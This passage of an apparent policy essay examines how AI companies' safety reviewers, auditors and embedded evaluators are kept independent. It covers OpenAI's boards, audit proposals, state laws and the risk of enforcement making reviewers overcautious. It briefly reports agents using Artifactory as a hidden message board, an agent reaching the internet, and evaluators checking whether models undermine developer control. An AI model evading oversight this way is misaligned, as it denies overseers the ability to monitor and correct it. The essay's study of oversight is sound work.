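The measures are most useful when their results differ. If Birch's committee caught every planted fault but obtained no changes to real launches, its members would be competent but its managers would be ignoring them, and the committee would need more power. If it obtained plenty of changes but missed the planted faults, it would need better information or different members, because more power would only produce more rewritten disclaimers.

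Managers should not tie the reviewers' pay to any of these numbers. A bonus for each fault caught would give reviewers good reason to find faults everywhere, and a bonus for speed would lead them to stop looking. A small company with three releases a year would have too few cases for most of the measures to be useful, so it would have to rely mainly on altered files and second readings.

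## Independence, outside auditors and the law

Someone has to plant the faults and reread the old decisions, and a company that hires a tester to do this can choose not to hire them again. Independence is easier to check as five separate facts than as a single quality that a reviewer either has or lacks: who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, who can remove them, who supplies their information and who supplies their staff.

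A review body can be independent in some ways and not in others. Suppose a judge appoints the chair of an AI company's review committee, a charity pays her, and only the judge can dismiss her. She will probably still approve whatever the launch team wants if all her information comes from that team's two-page summary. A university's institutional review board (IRB) is independent in different ways. Federal rules stop officials from overriding its refusals, but the university usually chooses its members and pays its staff.

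NASA also treats independence as having several parts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it sends software whose failure could endanger astronauts to a separate team with its own managers and budget, because separating only one of these would not be enough.

### OpenAI's two boards

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation controls most of the five parts. It appoints and removes the company's directors. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation's SSC can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so managers can't get around the committee by loosening them. The foundation must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

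If the foundation and the company disagree about which people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. So if the SSC reasonably needed ten engineers, the company would have to provide them. The SSC appears to have no dedicated staff, most likely because the foundation hasn't insisted on any.

But nearly the same people would make the request and receive it, since most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI, and that the director Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion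 contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Somebody outside the board ought to assess interests like these, although neither shows that a director would let a dangerous model through.

The attorneys general wanted the boards to overlap less by late October 2026. Under Delaware's version of the requirement, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, must stay off the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). For most of the year, only Kolter, the chair, was off it. In July OpenAI chose David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY as directors (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026), but both joined both boards, so neither counts toward the two.

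On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Under Delaware's text, his appointment met the deadline with more than six weeks to spare. California's slightly different text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count. But the clause more naturally reads as a way to get a second director off the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum.

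Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he has both expertise and old ties to the company. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government from his interest in OpenAI, but they don't restrict what he does on the SSC. They also deprive the government of one of its better-qualified evaluators.

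Christiano has been willing to criticise the industry in public. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he was putting the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and that he said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

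A director who talks like that is unlikely to approve a model just to please management. But his independence is personal, and the foundation could replace him with someone more agreeable when he leaves. He can also lose a vote. If the four people who served on the SSC in 2025 are all still members, he is the fifth, and three of the others sit on the company's board.

### Review boards paid by their clients

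Medical research has had more experience with paid outside reviewers. The share of certain investigational drug research reviewed by independent IRBs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO. Over the same period the number of these boards fell, largely because they merged, and private equity investment was part of the reason.

An independent board that refuses a study may lose a client. If it has 20 clients that pay equal fees, losing one cuts its income by 5%. A merged company with 400 such clients would lose only 0.25%, so consolidation could make refusal easier. Consolidation also leaves researchers fewer boards to try after a refusal. But investors who bought the company to expand it may not want to lose any clients, and a large board's recurring mistakes affect many more studies.

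No one knows whether independent boards are more lenient than university boards. In the test with the fake surgical device, one independent board was careless and two were vigilant, but the investigators sent nothing to a university board for comparison. There is no good comparison of speed either, though clients evidently want fast approval, since the investigators' fake board attracted a real company by advertising it.

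University review boards (IRBs) have a financial conflict too, because the universities that employ them want the grants. So their record doesn't establish that reviewers do worse work when the client pays them. The conflict created by client payment could be stronger in AI, where an auditor has only a handful of possible customers. An auditing firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

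Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay for outside supervision. No company could then cut off its own supervisor's funding. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts and went out of business after Enron collapsed.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor works inside the organisation but reports to its board instead of to the managers whose work they check. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions.

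For a review body, the most important thing to audit is decision-making. An auditor could check who approved each launch in the past year, whether anybody overrode an objection, and whether the reviewers had the test logs. At OpenAI, the auditor could also check when, if ever, the Safety and Security Committee was told about each of a sample of security incidents. The auditor could do this without being able to judge a virology test. Gomez and colleagues rate this kind of audit as the cheapest and the least disruptive to releases.

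The results of an audit of committees and escalation rules stay valid for longer than those of a model audit, because committees and rules change less often than models do. Gomez and colleagues argue for auditing different things at different intervals, citing a figure of one major release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would arrive after about three releases. That might be soon enough to find out that a committee never gets the logs, but much too late to find a fault in a particular model.

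Internal auditors' main advantage is access, because employees can handle secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. Their weakness is that the company pays them and its board can ignore them. At OpenAI, an audit that reported to the company's board would mostly reach directors who also sit on the foundation's board. The auditors would also have to report to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to give Kolter and Christiano a way to learn about problems without relying on executives.

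Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for some of the work. The outsiders add credibility and skills, and the company can keep its most sensitive material with its own staff. None of these auditors could stop a release unless the board gave them that power. If it did, they would be auditing decisions they had helped to make.

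### Third-party audits

An outside auditor's favorable report on a company's safety is more believable than an insider's, but only if the auditor has seen enough to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential information, including models' internal workings, training processes, decision records and staff interviews. The auditors would check the company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

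Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 describes the best current audits, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and look at the whole organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet possible, so for now audits are more reliable at catching a company's mistakes than at detecting deliberate deception.

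The grading helps readers interpret a clean report. Suppose an auditor interviews four managers, reads the files they provide and finds no sign that anyone bypassed the review committee. That finding is weak evidence if the managers chose the files, but much stronger evidence if the auditor compared a list of every model in use with the committee's approvals, as somebody could have done when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

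A change to a model or its safeguards can also make a recent audit misleading, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for an easy auditor. An "auditor of auditors," similar to the body that oversees American accounting firms, would be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

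Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work if audits became normal, helped write the paper. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, though the people who know most about auditing AI are bound to include those who do it.

An auditor can't stop a release unless a law, a contract or the company's own rules make the release depend on the audit. Otherwise the company can disagree with a critical report and go ahead.

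### Embedded evaluators

Both kinds of audit tend to look at what has already happened. Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it trains and tests a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which an outsider can't examine by testing the model alone.

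In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

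OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes narrower tasks for four outside organisations. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

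The fourth, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. An evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it, though Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

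Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees properly, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

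The list matters because employees often know which question an outsider has forgotten to ask. A junior engineer who had seen agents using Artifactory as a message board in May 2026 might have mentioned it to an evaluator over lunch, but she would have been less likely to if the evaluator had to tell the company.

Apollo has better terms for publishing than for talking to people. Mowshowitz quotes its explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing even if they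 might not learn about the monitor.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic offered bank supervision as a model for its evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing before OpenAI announced its programme, reply that Anthropic's comparison leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay. The supervisor follows known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. At the end of those steps, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

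| Check | What it can see | Who hears about problems | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In principle, everything inside the company | The board | Nothing |
| Third-party audit | Confidential material that the company agrees to show | The board and sometimes a regulator, with a summary for the public | Nothing, unless a release depends on the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | The systems, training runs and staff in their agreement | The company, then the public after redactions | Nothing |
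| Bank supervisor | The bank's affairs, from inside | The supervising authority | Products, dividends and finally the bank itself |

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside team that could stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. A company could grant this power by contract. They point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine them and expel those that failed. But they expect a lasting arrangement would need a law, because a company can decline to renew a contract.

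The banking comparison is limited because a supervisor can measure a bank's capital against a rule, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. An outside auditor with a veto could also become the kind of censor that courts have had to restrain, so it would need to meet deadlines, give written reasons and be subject to appeal. Evaluators without a veto avoid that danger, and they may still embarrass a company into delaying a release if they can publish freely.

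An oversight body may also have powers it doesn't use. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### What the law requires

American states have so far mostly required AI companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and keep their commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers,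 2026).

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits could reveal that a committee never receives test logs or that managers routinely ignore a safety officer's objections. How often the audits find such problems will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they are allowed to see.

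The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating a company's internal arrangements. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors could do this, but the company may choose others. The code makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them about a problem, but doesn't oblige them to stop anything.

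These rules help a review body indirectly. If managers at a company with a published framework skip a promised review, they break a public commitment as well as an internal procedure, and an employee who reports the skipped review has some legal protection. A short deadline for reporting incidents helps less when nobody recognises the incident, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

The law's main weakness is that companies write much of what it enforces. OpenAI, for instance, left the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging safeguards out of the framework that California enforces. A legislature could require each framework to identify who can stop a release, who appoints and removes that person or body, and who can override them. OpenAI's agreement with California already covers most of this for its Safety and Security Committee, but other companies have no such agreement.

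OpenAI itself has asked for stronger rules. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that the company wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face incident, calling for shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A law would apply equally to competitors and be harder to abandon than a pledge when business is poor.

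### Who watches the overseer

An outside overseer can be weakened as easily as an internal committee. In July 2025, the government dismissed Molly Klote, the director of OHRP, which oversees American IRBs, after six months in the job. Her deputy and a division director had already taken early retirement, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). The health department also disbanded SACHRP, its advisory committee on human research.

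Klote had persuaded the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay for routine audits of the research it funds, which would have been a large change for an office that inspects few boards. The agreement was verbal, and the plan stopped when the official who had agreed to it retired suddenly.

Klote wanted to remove unnecessary rules, so a weaker OHRP may not help researchers who dislike IRBs. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a post for five years to test parts of the Common Rule, some of them by randomised trial. "No one has collected data on any of these," she said of several requirements added in the latest revision. She was also adapting an online tool that would tell researchers whether their project needed review, but that work ended because nobody else knew how to do it. After the cuts, universities have the same rules, can expect fewer inspections and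 are less likely to learn which rules are useless.

OHRP was never very independent by the five-part test. The health department appoints its director, pays its staff and can dismiss them. California's attorney general is better protected from OpenAI, because voters choose him and the state pays him. The foundation must also reimburse his office for the reasonable cost of reviewing major changes such as a new owner, so OpenAI can't make such a review unaffordable. But a successor could lose interest, and the attorney general and OpenAI can end the memorandum by mutual consent.

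Adding another overseer above the last one raises the question of who oversees the new one. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this question has no final answer, and prefer several partly independent bodies that watch one another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, played a similar role for the Office for Human Research Protections and could criticise it publicly. GAO could not make the health department act, and four of its recommendations remain open. Still, without GAO's report, few people outside the field would know how rarely anyone inspected institutional review boards.

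### When enforcement makes reviewers too cautious

A strong overseer can also do damage. After federal regulators shut down research at several institutions around 2000, institutional review boards (IRBs) became more demanding, even in fields where nobody had found new harm. A penalty changes the threshold for releasing an AI model, and whether that helps depends on who bears the penalty.

Take the earlier example, with a benefit of 10, a loss of 90 and a right threshold of 10%. The launch manager, who counts only a tenth of the loss, has a threshold of about 53%. Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 81 whenever a released model causes harm. His threshold becomes

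10 ÷ (10 + 9 + 81) = 10%,

which is exactly right. But a reviewer who already counted the whole loss now has a threshold of 10 ÷ (10 + 90 + 81), or about 5.5%. She will refuse a model with a 7% chance of causing harm, although releasing it would gain 3 on average. The penalty corrects the manager and makes the careful reviewer too strict.

Penalties for harm should therefore fall on the company that profits from the release, not on the individual reviewer. This doesn't always prevent excessive caution, since universities passed their fear of a shutdown on to their review boards. But an AI company gains far more from a major release than a university gained from an interview project, so a $1 million fine is unlikely to scare the company into refusing a release.

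A fine that small is more likely to make lawyers keep the company's promises vague, because a vague framework is hard to violate. A regulator that can shut off a company's best product overnight, as the Commerce Department in effect did to Anthropic in June 2026, could lead executives to hold back harmless models out of fear, or to stop recording doubts that an investigator could later read.

Bank supervisors reduce this danger by using their mildest measures far more often than their strongest. An overseer that found a missing test log could ask for it, then order the company to supply it, and halt the release only if the company still refused. It could also treat problems a company reports more leniently than those it hides. Otherwise, the engineer who notices an agent on the internet in May has a good reason not to write it down.
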